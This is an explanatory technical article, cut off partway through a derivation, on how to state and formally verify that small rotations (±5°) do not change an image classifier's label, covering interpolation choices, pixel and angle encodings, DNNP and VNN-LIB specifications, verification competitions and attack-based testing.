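# Local robustness properties for image classifiers: proving that small rotations do not change the label

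## What a local robustness property states

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. For MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, the input is 28 × 28 = 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the output is ten scores, one per digit. In practice the function is a neural network, whose parameters are set by training on labelled examples. It is well documented that a slight change to an image the network labels correctly, such as a small rotation, can change the label. Some of these changes are too slight for a person to notice.

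A local robustness property is the claim that every input in a stated neighbourhood of one particular image gets the same label. In the running example, the neighbourhood consists of a test image rotated by any angle from −5° to +5°.

A local robustness property is a modest claim about a classifier. Researchers settled for it because nobody can write down the full requirement. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) points out that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because the network should ideally match human perception, which nobody can express as a formula. A developer can still state precisely that an image of a 7 should keep its label under a small rotation.

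### Precondition and postcondition

Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) states such properties as a precondition on inputs and a postcondition on outputs. The property holds if every input that meets the precondition produces an output that meets the postcondition. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls these conditions the "input specification" and "output specification".

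Write x for the test image, R_θ x for the same image turned by the angle θ, f_i for the score of class i, and c for the correct class. The running example is then

for all θ in [−5°, 5°] and all i ≠ c: f_c(R_θ x) > f_i(R_θ x).

The precondition is that the input is an image of the form R_θ x with θ in the range. These images make up the neighbourhood. The postcondition is that class c scores highest. A counterexample is an input that meets the precondition and violates the postcondition, which here means a single angle in the range at which some other class scores at least as high as c.

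The choice of c affects what the property guarantees. One of Albarghouthi's examples requires only that the network give the altered image the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. A network that reads a certain 7 as a 1 at every angle satisfies this version. It fails if c is fixed as the correct label, as he does in a later chapter.

The range of rotations needs a justification from outside the mathematics. Huang and colleagues let the user choose the region around an image, assuming that a human observer would give everything in it the same class. This assumption almost certainly holds for a digit turned by 5°, but it fails for a 6 turned by 180°, which becomes a 9, so a classifier that kept its label would be wrong. No verifier can check the assumption, because it concerns what people see.

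### Building the rotated image

The symbol R_θ x stands for three steps. All three are part of the precondition, because a different choice at any step gives a different set of images. The formulas here follow *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022).

Start with coordinates measured from the middle of the picture. In an image with H rows and W columns, both counted from zero, the pixel in row i and column j sits at

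u = j − (W − 1)/2, v = (H − 1)/2 − i.

On a 28×28 image the middle falls between four pixels, and every coordinate is a whole number plus a half.

The program then works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it computes the point in the old image that the rotation carries there. (Working forwards would leave some new pixels with no value at all.) For an anticlockwise turn by θ, the inverse rotation gives the source point

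u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ, v′ = −u sin θ + v cos θ.

The source point rarely coincides with a pixel of the old image, so the program has to estimate a value there. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, with nearer pixels counting for more:

value = Σ x(n, m) · max(0, 1 − |v′ − v_n|) · max(0, 1 − |u′ − u_m|),

where x(n, m) is the old pixel in row n and column m, and (u_m, v_n) is its position. The sum formally runs over the whole image, but a pixel a full unit or more away in either direction has weight zero.

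The pixel in row 13, column 23 sits at u = 9.5, v = 0.5. When the image is turned by 5°, the pixel's source point is u′ ≈ 9.51, v′ ≈ −0.33. This point is 0.83 of a pixel lower and has barely moved horizontally, so row 14 contributes about 83% of the value and row 13 contributes 17%. If the lower edge of a white horizontal stroke runs between these rows, with row 13 white and row 14 black, the pixel's value falls from 1 to 0.17.

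Some source points lie outside the old image. The top right corner pixel, at u = v = 13.5, has its source at u′ ≈ 14.6 after a 5° turn, more than a pixel beyond the last column. Padding supplies the missing values. Yang and colleagues pad with zeros by default and also describe other schemes, such as repeating the border pixels. Zero padding is invisible on MNIST because the background is already black, but it puts dark wedges at the corners of a photograph.

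The property also depends on the choice of rotation centre. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) uses half the image width and height, which in whole-number pixel indices is half a pixel from the true middle in each direction. At 5°, this difference shifts the rotated image by about 0.06 of a pixel, so "rotation by up to 5°" refers to slightly different sets of images for the two centres.

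With these choices fixed, θ determines all 784 pixel values. Each possible image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and the rotated images form a curve in that space that passes through x at θ = 0. The curve has no gaps, because bilinear interpolation is continuous. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) note in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* that the interpolation is smooth only inside each cell of the pixel grid, so the curve can have corners where a source point crosses from one cell into the next. The curve is also not convex, because the average of two rotated images is a kind of double exposure that, in general, no rotation of x produces. This makes the curve hard to use directly in verification, since the standard tools take a convex set as input.

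### The usual ball, and why it does not fit

The local definition became a standard target in the first wave of papers on neural-network verification. Huang and colleagues posted theirs in October 2016, and it appeared at a verification conference in 2017. They defined safety for an individual decision, that is, an unchanged class throughout a region around one image, and noted that others already called the idea pointwise robustness or local adversarial robustness. The wording that stuck is in Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, who presented it as a common definition and claimed no novelty for it. A network N is δ-locally-robust at a point x₀ if and only if

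for all x: ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀).

"Local" refers to the neighbourhood around x₀. They also defined a global version, which covers a whole region of inputs at once and is much harder to check. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses essentially the same definition of local robustness, with ε in place of δ.

The double bars denote a distance between images, usually the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The neighbourhood is then a "ball" of radius ε that contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε. Geometrically it is a box, because each pixel can change independently of the others. Most local robustness verifiers target this shape, according to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Part of its appeal is surely that 784 intervals, one per pixel,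 describe it exactly.

Local robustness can also be defined over sets that are not balls. *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy* (Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues, 2023) defines it for any set of inputs that contains x. One of its examples fixes every feature of a person's record except a sensitive one, such as gender. *FocusBranch* (2026) deals with images in which up to a fixed number of pixels may change. The rotation curve is another such neighbourhood.

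A proof about a ball covers the rotations only if the ball contains the whole curve, which requires a large radius. A 5° turn moves a point 10 units from the centre by 2 · 10 · sin 2.5° ≈ 0.87 of a pixel. At the edge of a stroke, this shift can change a pixel's value by most of the scale, as with the one that fell from 1 to 0.17. A ball around that image must therefore have a radius of at least 0.83 to contain the rotations.

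A ball of radius 0.83 is far too large. Any pixel value between 0.17 and 0.83 lies within 0.83 of every value on the scale, so the ball contains a version of every image with its contrast reduced to about two thirds. A ball of this size around a 7 therefore includes legible 3s. The problem starts at radius 0.5, where the ball around any image contains the uniform mid-grey image. No classifier could then satisfy the property for both a 3 and a 7, because it would have to give the grey image two labels. Albarghouthi makes a similar point about radius 1, where the ball contains the all-black and all-white images.

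A small ball, by contrast, contains too few of the rotated images. In his brightness example, Albarghouthi lets each pixel vary by 0.1. Rotating the image with the stroke edge by about 0.6° puts it outside a ball of that radius, so a proof for the ball would leave nearly all of the ±5° range uncovered. A developer who cares about rotation has to state the property in terms of the angle.

### Why a list of tests is not a proof

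The margin turns the postcondition into a single number. It is the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score:

m(θ) = f_c(R_θ x) − max over i ≠ c of f_i(R_θ x).

The label holds while the margin is positive, and the property is that m(θ) > 0 for every θ from −5° to 5°.

The obvious way to check this is to rotate the image by various angles and run the classifier on each result. Suppose the margin for some image happened to be

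m(θ) = (θ − 3.4)(θ − 3.6),

with θ in degrees. At 0° it is 12.24, and at 3° and 4° it is 0.24. Someone who tests all eleven whole degrees finds a positive margin every time. Yet the property is false, because the margin is negative everywhere between 3.4° and 3.6°. Testing every half degree would catch this dip, at 3.5°, and would miss another one that fitted between 3.5° and 4°. With bilinear interpolation the rotated images form an uncountable set, as Balunović and colleagues observe, so no finite list of tests runs through them all.

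Tests prove the property only when combined with a bound on how much the margin can change between them. In the invented example, the margin changes by at most 1 per degree between 3° and 4°. The value of 0.24 at 3° therefore guarantees the label until just short of 3.24°, and the value at 4° guarantees it down to just above 3.76°. The angles from 3.24° to 3.76° remain unproven, and the counterexamples lie in that range. For a real network, nobody has a formula for m, and a useful bound on its slope takes work to compute.

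### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier is a program that takes a network and a property and tries to determine whether the property holds. The verifier used by Katz and colleagues searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets the precondition but gets the wrong label. If the verifier establishes that no counterexample exists, it has proved the property. It may also stop without an answer. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) lists all three outcomes for Marabou, a widely used verifier, and attributes the inconclusive results to timeouts or to activation functions that Marabou cannot fully resolve. On the very small networks in that study, which had one layer of ten neurons, Marabou always reached an answer.

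A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every property put to it. A proof can be trusted only if the verifier is sound. Completeness is also desirable, but it takes a lot of computation. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLUs is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The difficulty comes from the ReLU, a common building block that passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Each ReLU gives the verifier two cases to consider, so n of them can give 2ⁿ combinations.

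In early experiments, proving robustness could take hours even for a small network. In their robustness paper, Katz and colleagues checked whether small input changes could move any score of an aircraft collision avoidance network by more than a set tolerance. The network had only five inputs and 300 ReLUs. At one input point, with the tolerance at 0.01, their program found a counterexample in 5 seconds. With the tolerance at 0.03, the property was true, and the proof took 38,161 seconds (more than ten and a half hours) on one machine.

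Incomplete verifiers avoid the case-by-case search by computing, for each class, a range that is certain to contain its score over the whole neighbourhood. Yang and colleagues then take the worst case, with the correct class at the bottom of its range and every other class at the top of its own. If the correct class still has the highest score, this proves the property. Otherwise the check is inconclusive, because the computed ranges may be wider than the range of scores the network produces.

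A verifier that bounds each class score separately can fail to prove a true property, as an example from Albarghouthi's book shows. Suppose that one class has the score 2 + a and class c has the score 4 + a + b, where a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The scores range from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 6, and the check fails because these ranges overlap. Subtracting the first score from the second cancels a and leaves a margin of 2 + b, which is never below 1. A verifier that tracks the terms the scores share can therefore prove the property.

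The exact curve of rotated images is too irregular for the standard tools, so Cohen and colleagues, like others before them, enclose it in a larger, simpler set and verify the network on that set. A proof for the larger set also covers the curve, so the procedure remains sound. However, an input that violates the property in the larger set may not be a rotation of x, so the procedure is incomplete even when the network verifier is complete.

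Researchers compare networks by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves the property. If the verifier is sound, the property holds for at least this share of the images. The true share may be higher because undecided images count as failures.

Some published percentages use a different denominator. Balunović and colleagues drew 100 test images for each experiment and discarded those that the network misclassified without any rotation. For rotations of up to 10° on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report that their method certified 87.8% of the remaining images, an older interval method certified 28.4%, and attacks succeeded on 10.8%. These figures are consistent only with a remainder of 74 images, of which the newer method certified 65, the older one certified 21, and attacks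 succeeded on 8. On the same network and for the same property, the older method therefore left 45 images undecided and the newer one left 1. The newer method's certified accuracy is 65% rather than 87.8%, because certified accuracy also counts the 26 images that the network misclassified without rotation.

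## Writing the ±5° property for a verifier

Developers settle for properties of this kind partly because human perception has no formula. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives another reason by comparing neural networks with ordinary programs. A programmer gives each operation in an ordinary program a job, so someone patient could state what must be true before and after it. Training produces a network's internal logic automatically, and even its designers often cannot say what a given step is for. Specifying a self-driving car completely would mean re-creating the logic of a human driver. It is much easier to require that the steering angle stay about the same when the light changes on the same road. Likewise, developers can require that a slight turn not change the classifier's answer, even though nobody can define a stop sign in terms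 of pixel values.

Pei and colleagues build such requirements from four parts: an input x, a transformation T, a set of parameter values for T, and a check P on the output. The model f is "locally safe" for x if P(f(T(x; θ))) holds for every θ in the set. In the running example, T is rotation, the set is the interval from −5° to 5°, and P compares the class scores. A developer has to specify all four parts before running a verifier. Pei and colleagues' tool, VeriVis, runs the model on every distinct rotated image, as the next section describes.

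### What the developer has to fix

The first part of the property is the test image. Each picture of a 7 has its own curve of rotated images, so a proof for one picture does not carry over to another.

The property can use either the true label or the label the network predicts for the unrotated image. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) define "classification robustness" with the true label but argue for comparing the output with the network's output on the original image. They argue that a robustness penalty based on the true label mixes accuracy with robustness during training, because it also penalizes a network that is stable around an image but misclassifies it. They add that a small change to an ambiguous image perhaps ought to change its class. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* uses the predicted label, as does *Towards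 Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019).

The two versions differ only for images that the network misclassifies at 0°, such as the 7 that it classifies as a 1 at every angle. A count of proved predicted-label properties can exceed the certified accuracy because it can include images like this 7. For a stop sign, the property should surely use the true label.

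A proof for ±5° also covers ±3°, whereas a counterexample at 4° refutes the ±5° property but leaves the ±3° one open. Instead of fixing the range in advance, Mohapatra and colleagues search for the largest range they can prove for each image. A developer with a particular use in mind would prefer to derive the range from operating conditions, as in the later case on camera rotation.

The centre of rotation matters more than the half-pixel discrepancy in the previous section suggests. Rotating an image about a different centre is equivalent to rotating it about the middle and then shifting it by 2 sin(θ/2) times the distance between the centres. At 5° this factor is about 0.087. The corner pixel of a 28×28 image lies 19.1 pixels from the middle, so using it as the centre adds a shift of about 1.7 pixels. The range is still ±5°, but the property now requires the label to stay the same when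 the digit is shifted as well as rotated.

The choice of interpolation rule changes the pixel values in the rotated image. Bilinear interpolation weights each original pixel by the product of a horizontal and a vertical weight. Mohapatra and colleagues instead give each original pixel a weight of one minus its straight-line distance from the source point, or zero if it is more than a pixel away, and divide by the sum of the weights. If the source point is 0.3 of a pixel to the right of the nearest pixel and 0.3 below it, bilinear interpolation gives the nearest pixel 49% of the weight and the diagonally opposite pixel 9%, while the distance rule gives them 54% and 1%. If only the diagonal pixel is white, the new pixel is therefore 0.09 under bilinear interpolation and 0.01 under the distance rule.

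Padding can make a larger difference. Yang and colleagues use zeros by default, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues extend the border pixels outwards. Suppose a small photograph has a bright sky of value 0.9. After a 5° turn, its top right corner pixel is 0 with zero padding and about 0.9 with extended borders. (The case on camera rotation includes an experiment on padding.)

The order of operations also matters, because many networks expect normalized pixel values, with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) uses a mean of 0.2860 and a standard deviation of 0.3530 in an example for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. Black then becomes −0.81, and zero becomes a dark grey. If a developer rotates the image after normalizing it and pads with zeros, the corners will be grey instead of black.

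The last choice is how strict the postcondition should be. Pei and colleagues call a classifier "k-safe" if its top label for the altered image is always among its k highest-scoring labels for the original. With k = 1, the label must stay the same. A developer might instead want the original label to stay among the top k after rotation, which is a different property. Suppose k = 2 and the network ranks the labels for an image as 7, 1, 9. If the ranking after a 4° turn is 1, 9, 7, the k-safe condition holds because 1 was in the original top two, but the alternative fails because 7 has dropped to third. If the new ranking is 9, 7, 1, the k-safe condition fails because 9 was not in the original top two, but the alternative holds because 7 is still in the top two.

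### Pixel encoding: an interval for every pixel

A developer can describe the rotated images to a verifier by giving bounds on the pixels. For each of the 784 pixels, the developer works out the lowest value l_p and the highest value u_p that it takes anywhere between −5° and 5°. The precondition is then

l_p ≤ X_p ≤ u_p for every pixel p.

This set is also a box, but its sides have different lengths. A background pixel far from any stroke stays at 0, so its interval has width zero. This makes the box much smaller than the ball of radius 0.83 from the previous section. Nearly every verifier accepts boxes, and the network file doesn't need to change.

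However, the box does not capture how pixel values change together. Suppose a test image has a long white horizontal bar in rows 12 and 13. The pixel in row 13, column 23, near the right end, is the one from the earlier example. It falls from 1 to 0.17 as the angle goes from 0° to 5°. When the image turns the other way, the pixel stays at 1, because its source point moves up into row 12, which is also white. The matching pixel near the left end, in row 13, column 4, does the reverse. Both pixels get the interval from 0.17 to 1, so the box contains an image in which both are at 0.17. No rotation produces that image, because any rotation that darkens one of these pixels leaves the other white.

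Suppose the margin were a + b − 1, where a and b are these two pixels' values. On the curve of rotated images, a + b never falls below 1.17, so the margin is at least 0.17 and the property is true. In the box, a + b can be as low as 0.34, which gives a margin of −0.66, so the verifier cannot prove the property. Splitting the range at 0° fixes this example. Between 0° and 5° the left pixel is always 1, so the smaller box gives the correct minimum of 1.17, and the other half works the same way. A real network responds to hundreds of pixels that all change at once, so the developer would have to split the range into far more pieces.

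Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, note the same problem with pixel-by-pixel bounds when a camera's angle changes slightly. Mohapatra and colleagues measured the loss for changes of colour but do not tabulate a similar comparison for rotation. For one fully connected CIFAR-10 network, separate pixel intervals let them certify an average hue shift of about 1.7° on the colour wheel. Treating the shift as a single number raised this to about 21°, and splitting the range raised it to 58°. A grid search found wrong labels at 87° on average, so the pixel intervals had missed nearly all of the provable robustness.

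The developer also has to make sure the pixel bounds hold for every angle in the range. As with the margin, testing a finite list of angles is not enough. If one interval is too narrow, the box leaves out some rotated images, and a "proof" may be wrong even if the verifier is sound. Linear pixel bounds, explained in a later section, let each pixel's limits vary with the angle, so they keep some of the dependence on angle that the box loses.

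### Angle encoding: rotation as the first layer

The other approach is to build the rotation into the network. The developer puts a layer in front of the classifier that takes θ as its input and outputs the rotated image. The pixels of the test image become constants inside this layer. If g_x(θ) stands for the rotated image, the verifier receives the combined function f(g_x(θ)), which has one input and ten outputs. The whole precondition is

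−5 ≤ θ ≤ 5.

This set contains only the rotations of x, so any counterexample is a real one. Each counterexample is a single angle, and the developer can rotate the image by that angle and look at the result. However, each test image needs its own version of the network file, and the verifier has to analyze the rotation as well as the classifier.

Mohapatra and colleagues were early users of this encoding, in a tool called Semantify-NN. They wrote rotation and changes of hue, saturation, lightness, brightness and contrast as layers in front of an existing network. An ordinary verifier can then check the combined network, as long as it can enclose every function in the new layer between two straight lines.

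This works well for colour changes, because the functions involved are already close to straight lines. Rotation is much harder. Each new pixel is a weighted sum of old pixels, and each weight depends on the angle. A typical weight is zero at most angles, rises to as much as 1 within a narrow range, and falls back to zero. Over a wide range of angles, two straight lines that enclose such a spike also enclose a lot of empty space, so the verifier has to allow for the old pixel contributing strongly at angles where it contributes nothing.

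Mohapatra and colleagues also prove a more basic limit on verifiers of this type. If a single pass, using one set of straight-line bounds, proves the label for a set of images, it also proves the label for every weighted average of those images. Averages of rotated images are the double exposures from the previous section, and over a wide range of angles some of them may look like a different class. In that case, a single pass cannot prove the label, even if the network classifies every rotation correctly.

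So the developer has to split the range of angles. Mohapatra and colleagues found that they would need around 40,000 pieces for good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which was too many to verify one at a time, so they used "implicit" splitting. The verifier computes the range of each neuron's input separately for every small piece and merges these ranges. It then constructs its straight-line bounds, the step that takes the most computation, once for all the pieces together. The table gives the average angle they certified, in degrees, for five of their networks. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs.

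| Network | Single pass | 10 implicit splits | 100 implicit splits in every 0.5° | Smallest angle where grid search succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.627 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.006 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.041 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 |

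Without splitting, the angle encoding is close to useless for the ±5° property. On CIFAR-10, a single pass certified less than 0.01°. With the finest splitting, all five averages exceed 5°. That setting divides the interval from −5° to 5° into 20 parts of 100 pieces each, for a total of 2,000 pieces, each 0.005° wide.

These averages do not show how many images reach 5°. The experiments also used a randomly chosen wrong class as the target for each of 200 test images. If the certificates cover only that class, they are weaker than the property here, which requires that no other class win. Estornell and colleagues write that the approach often gives loose or uninformative bounds, which fits the single-pass column better than the heavily split one. The section on GPU verifiers covers a newer tool, Super-DeepG, whose rotation layer uses the same idea.

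### Why "unsatisfiable" means proved

Since many verifiers search for a counterexample, the developer hands them a description of one. For a test image of a 7, this is

−5 ≤ θ ≤ 5, and f_0 ≥ f_7 or f_1 ≥ f_7 or … or f_9 ≥ f_7,

where the scores are those of the rotated image and the list runs through the nine classes other than 7. The precondition stays as it was. The postcondition appears in negated form: instead of 7 scoring higher than every other class, some other class scores at least as high as 7.

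If no angle meets these conditions, the description is unsatisfiable, so no counterexample exists and the property holds. If some angle does, the description is satisfiable and the property is false. Verifiers usually shorten these answers to "unsat" and "sat". *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out the same convention for the field's annual contest.

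A developer can easily forget the negation and write that 7 scores highest. An accurate network satisfies this at θ = 0, so the verifier returns "sat" almost immediately, which shows only that the network labels the image correctly at one angle.

A "sat" answer refutes the property with the angle encoding, but with the pixel encoding the reported image, like the bar with both ends darkened, may not be a rotation of x. In that case the property remains undecided. An "unsat" answer from a sound verifier proves the property with either encoding, provided the pixel intervals are correct.

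### The property in DNNP

For years, each verifier accepted properties in its own way. In two early ones, Reluplex and Neurify, properties were written into the program itself. Shriver and colleagues built DNNV so that users wouldn't have to rewrite a property for each verifier. It takes a network in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, along with a property and the name of one of 13 verifiers. DNNV translates the problem for that verifier and reports sat, unsat or unknown. If the result is sat, it runs the network on the counterexample to confirm the violation. By their count, DNNV raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

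Users write the property in DNNP, a small language embedded in Python. The published example describes a pixel ball. Adapted to the pixel encoding of the ±5° property, it would look roughly like this:

```python
from dnnv.properties import *
import numpy as np

N  = Network("N")
x  = np.load("seven.npy")      # the test image
lo = np.load("lowest.npy")     # lowest value of each pixel, -5 to 5 degrees
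hi = np.load("highest.npy")    # highest value of each pixel

Forall(
    x_,
    Implies(
        lo <= x_ <= hi,
        argmax(N(x_)) == argmax(N(x)),
    ),
)
```

DNNP expresses the property in positive form, as a precondition that implies a postcondition, and DNNV negates it. The code uses the predicted label, `argmax(N(x))`. Replacing that expression with 7 would give the true-label version.

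For the angle encoding, the network file would include the rotation layer, and the precondition would reduce to `-5 <= t <= 5`. A verifier can run this only if it supports the operations in that layer. When Shriver and colleagues counted, DNNV supported 31 ONNX operations and Marabou only 12.

### The property in VNN-LIB

VNN-LIB is the format that most verifiers now share, and files in it describe counterexamples directly. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, report that solvers ended up with incompatible variants of it. Their version 2.0 has a formal grammar and a precise definition of when a query is satisfiable. After a line that gives the version number, the angle encoding for a 7 would read:

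```
(declare-network rotated_seven
  (declare-input  T real [1,1])
  (declare-output Y real [1,10]))

(assert (>= T[0,0] -5.0))
(assert (<= T[0,0] 5.0))
(assert (or (>= Y[0,0] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,7])
            (>= Y[0,3] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,4] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,5] Y[0,7])
            (>= Y[0,6] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,8] Y[0,7]) (>= Y[0,9] Y[0,7])))
```

The nine comparisons have to be inside a single `or`. A counterexample must satisfy all the assertions at once, so nine separate assertions would describe an angle at which every other class scores at least as high as 7. An "unsat" answer would then show only that 7 always scores higher than at least one other class.

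For the pixel encoding, the input is a 28×28 image and the file has 1,568 bounds, two per pixel. The right end of the bar gets these:

```
(assert (>= X[0,13,23] 0.17))
(assert (<= X[0,13,23] 1.0))
```

The exact minimum is about 0.1701, and rounding it down keeps the box large enough. Rounding it up would cut off some rotated images.

VNN-LIB has no `argmax`, so the developer runs the network once and writes the predicted label, 7, into the file. A reader of the file cannot tell whether 7 is the true label or the predicted one. If a retrained network classifies the unrotated image as a 1, the VNN-LIB property becomes false, while the DNNP version uses the new label.

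The word `real` in the declaration is new in version 2.0. Networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, but many verifiers treat networks as exact functions of real numbers. Declaring the type as `real` explicitly permits this, even though the result may be unsound for the network as it runs. A developer who wants a guarantee for the running program can declare a type such as `float32` instead, but then needs a verifier that handles rounding correctly.

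Version 2.0 also allows several networks in one query, networks with several inputs, and references to values inside a network. Such references could be useful for rotation because the rotated image is an intermediate value in the angle encoding. A developer could add the 1,568 pixel bounds as extra assertions. Correct bounds leave the answer unchanged and may help the solver.

The grammar provides addition, subtraction and multiplication but no sine or cosine, so a developer has to put the rotation formula in the network rather than the specification. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers of ml4acopf, a power-grid benchmark, did the same with their trigonometric formulas.

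A rotation layer may not need trigonometry. The source point of a pixel (u, v) is u′ = uc + vs, v′ = −us + vc, where c and s are the cosine and sine of the angle. The layer could take c and s as its two inputs, with the bounds 0.9961 ≤ c ≤ 1 and −0.0872 ≤ s ≤ 0.0872 and the condition c² + s² = 1. If a verifier cannot handle that condition, the developer can leave it out. A proof still covers every rotation in the range, because removing the condition only adds images that are up to about 0.4% larger or smaller than the original.

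Developers don't have to write VNN-LIB by hand. Roy and colleagues intend it as a common target for higher-level tools such as DNNV and the specification language Vehicle.

### What the competition benchmarks contain

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, has run since 2020 and uses VNN-LIB. In 2025 it had 25 benchmarks, each a set of related verification problems. Some vision benchmarks are about pixel changes. The one for vision transformers, a newer type of image network, allows every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image to change by up to 1/255. The problems in another, for a network with 138 million parameters, range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 pixel values.

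None of the benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues list under image classification uses the angle encoding. That encoding would have one input that can vary, while their overview gives between 784 and about 150,000 for these benchmarks. The list alone doesn't rule out a rotation in the pixel encoding, which also has one input per pixel value.

Two other 2025 benchmarks resemble the angle encoding because they place an image-generating network in front of the network under test. In one, the generator produces a camera image from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that vary the scene. The other concerns an aircraft on a taxiway, and its four inputs include the heading angle relative to the centre line. A rotation layer computes the rotated image from a formula, but these benchmarks use a trained network to generate the image, so a proof covers the images which that network generates.

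Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that all 24 main-track benchmarks came in both versions of VNN-LIB, and that the organisers aim to use only version 2.0 from next year. The input counts for image classification stayed the same.

The organisers also now require counterexamples to meet the precondition exactly. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance, and under such a rule one verifier could prove the ±5° property while another "refuted" it with an angle of 5.00001°.

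A verifier's rank in this contest is fairly weak evidence of how well it would handle rotations. The strongest evidence that it would handle them well would be good results on ml4acopf, which includes sines and cosines, and on the two benchmarks with image generators.

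## Testing every distinct rotated image

The check on the ±5° property that needs the least computation is an attack, which tries various angles in search of a counterexample. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using rotations of up to 30° either way. Their grid search tries 31 angles, 2° apart, and counts an image as correctly classified only if the label is right at all of them.

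| Dataset | Accuracy without rotation | After one random rotation | Right at all 31 angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 75.4% | 24.7% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 67.9% | 45.0% |

On CIFAR-10, a random rotation usually causes no error, but the network misclassified nearly three quarters of the images it had originally classified correctly at one or more angles on the grid. Rotation pushes the corners of an image out of the frame, which might have explained the errors, so Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a black border wide enough that nothing was lost. The share of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly across the whole grid fell further, to 12.4%.

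Only five of the 31 angles lie between −5° and 5°, so these results don't show how many images would fail the property in the running example.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which a classifier mislabels individual images and found that these angles often form several separate bands, with correct labels in between. Correct labels at 2° and 4° are therefore weak evidence that the label at 3° is correct.

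The same unevenness hampers attacks that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change of angle increases the network's error fastest. These attacks work well when every pixel can change independently, but for rotations they tend to get stuck at an angle where the error is only slightly higher than at nearby angles. In one comparison, the attacker could rotate each CIFAR-10 image and shift it by up to 3 pixels. The standard network's accuracy was 62.7% after 200 gradient steps per image, 20.1% after ten random tries per image, and 2.8% after a full grid search. The gradient attack therefore failed to find an existing counterexample for about 60% of the test images.

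A grid can also miss counterexamples. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes a test with a finer grid of 7,500 combinations of rotation and shift, which lowered accuracy only slightly compared with a coarser grid. The small drop suggests that the coarser grid estimates average accuracy well, but each image behind the drop had a counterexample that the coarser grid missed.

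In *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020) estimate robustness by sampling random rotations and shifts of an image and computing its "neighbor accuracy", the share that the network classifies correctly. With their threshold of 0.75, an image can count as robust even if the network misclassifies almost a quarter of its sampled copies. The estimate is useful for flagging inputs that need closer inspection, but it does not prove the property here, which allows no exceptions.

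### How rounding makes the set finite

Testing can prove the property if the tests cover every image in the neighbourhood. VeriVis, a tool by Pei and colleagues, does this by giving each new pixel the value of the old pixel nearest to its source point, instead of using bilinear interpolation. A tiny change of angle then usually leaves the image unchanged, because every source point still rounds to the same pixel. The image can change only at critical angles, where a source point crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns.

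Take an image with an odd number of rows and columns, so that the middle is itself a pixel and all coordinates are whole numbers. Consider the pixel at (10, 0), ten places to the right of the middle. When the image turns by θ, the pixel's source point moves 10 · sin θ away from its row. It rounds to the next row once

10 · sin θ = 0.5, which gives θ ≈ 2.87°.

The row next changes when 10 · sin θ = 1.5, at about 8.6°, and the column doesn't change until 18.2°. Between −5° and 5°, this pixel therefore has two critical angles, −2.87° and 2.87°, and takes at most three different values. The pixel at (5, 0) never changes in this range, since 5 · sin 5° is only 0.44.

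For a pixel at any position (i, j), let (i′, j′) be a point where its circular path crosses one of the halfway lines. The size of the critical angle is the angle between the two positions as seen from the middle:

θ = arccos( (i·i′ + j·j′) / (√(i² + j²) · √(i′² + j′²)) ).

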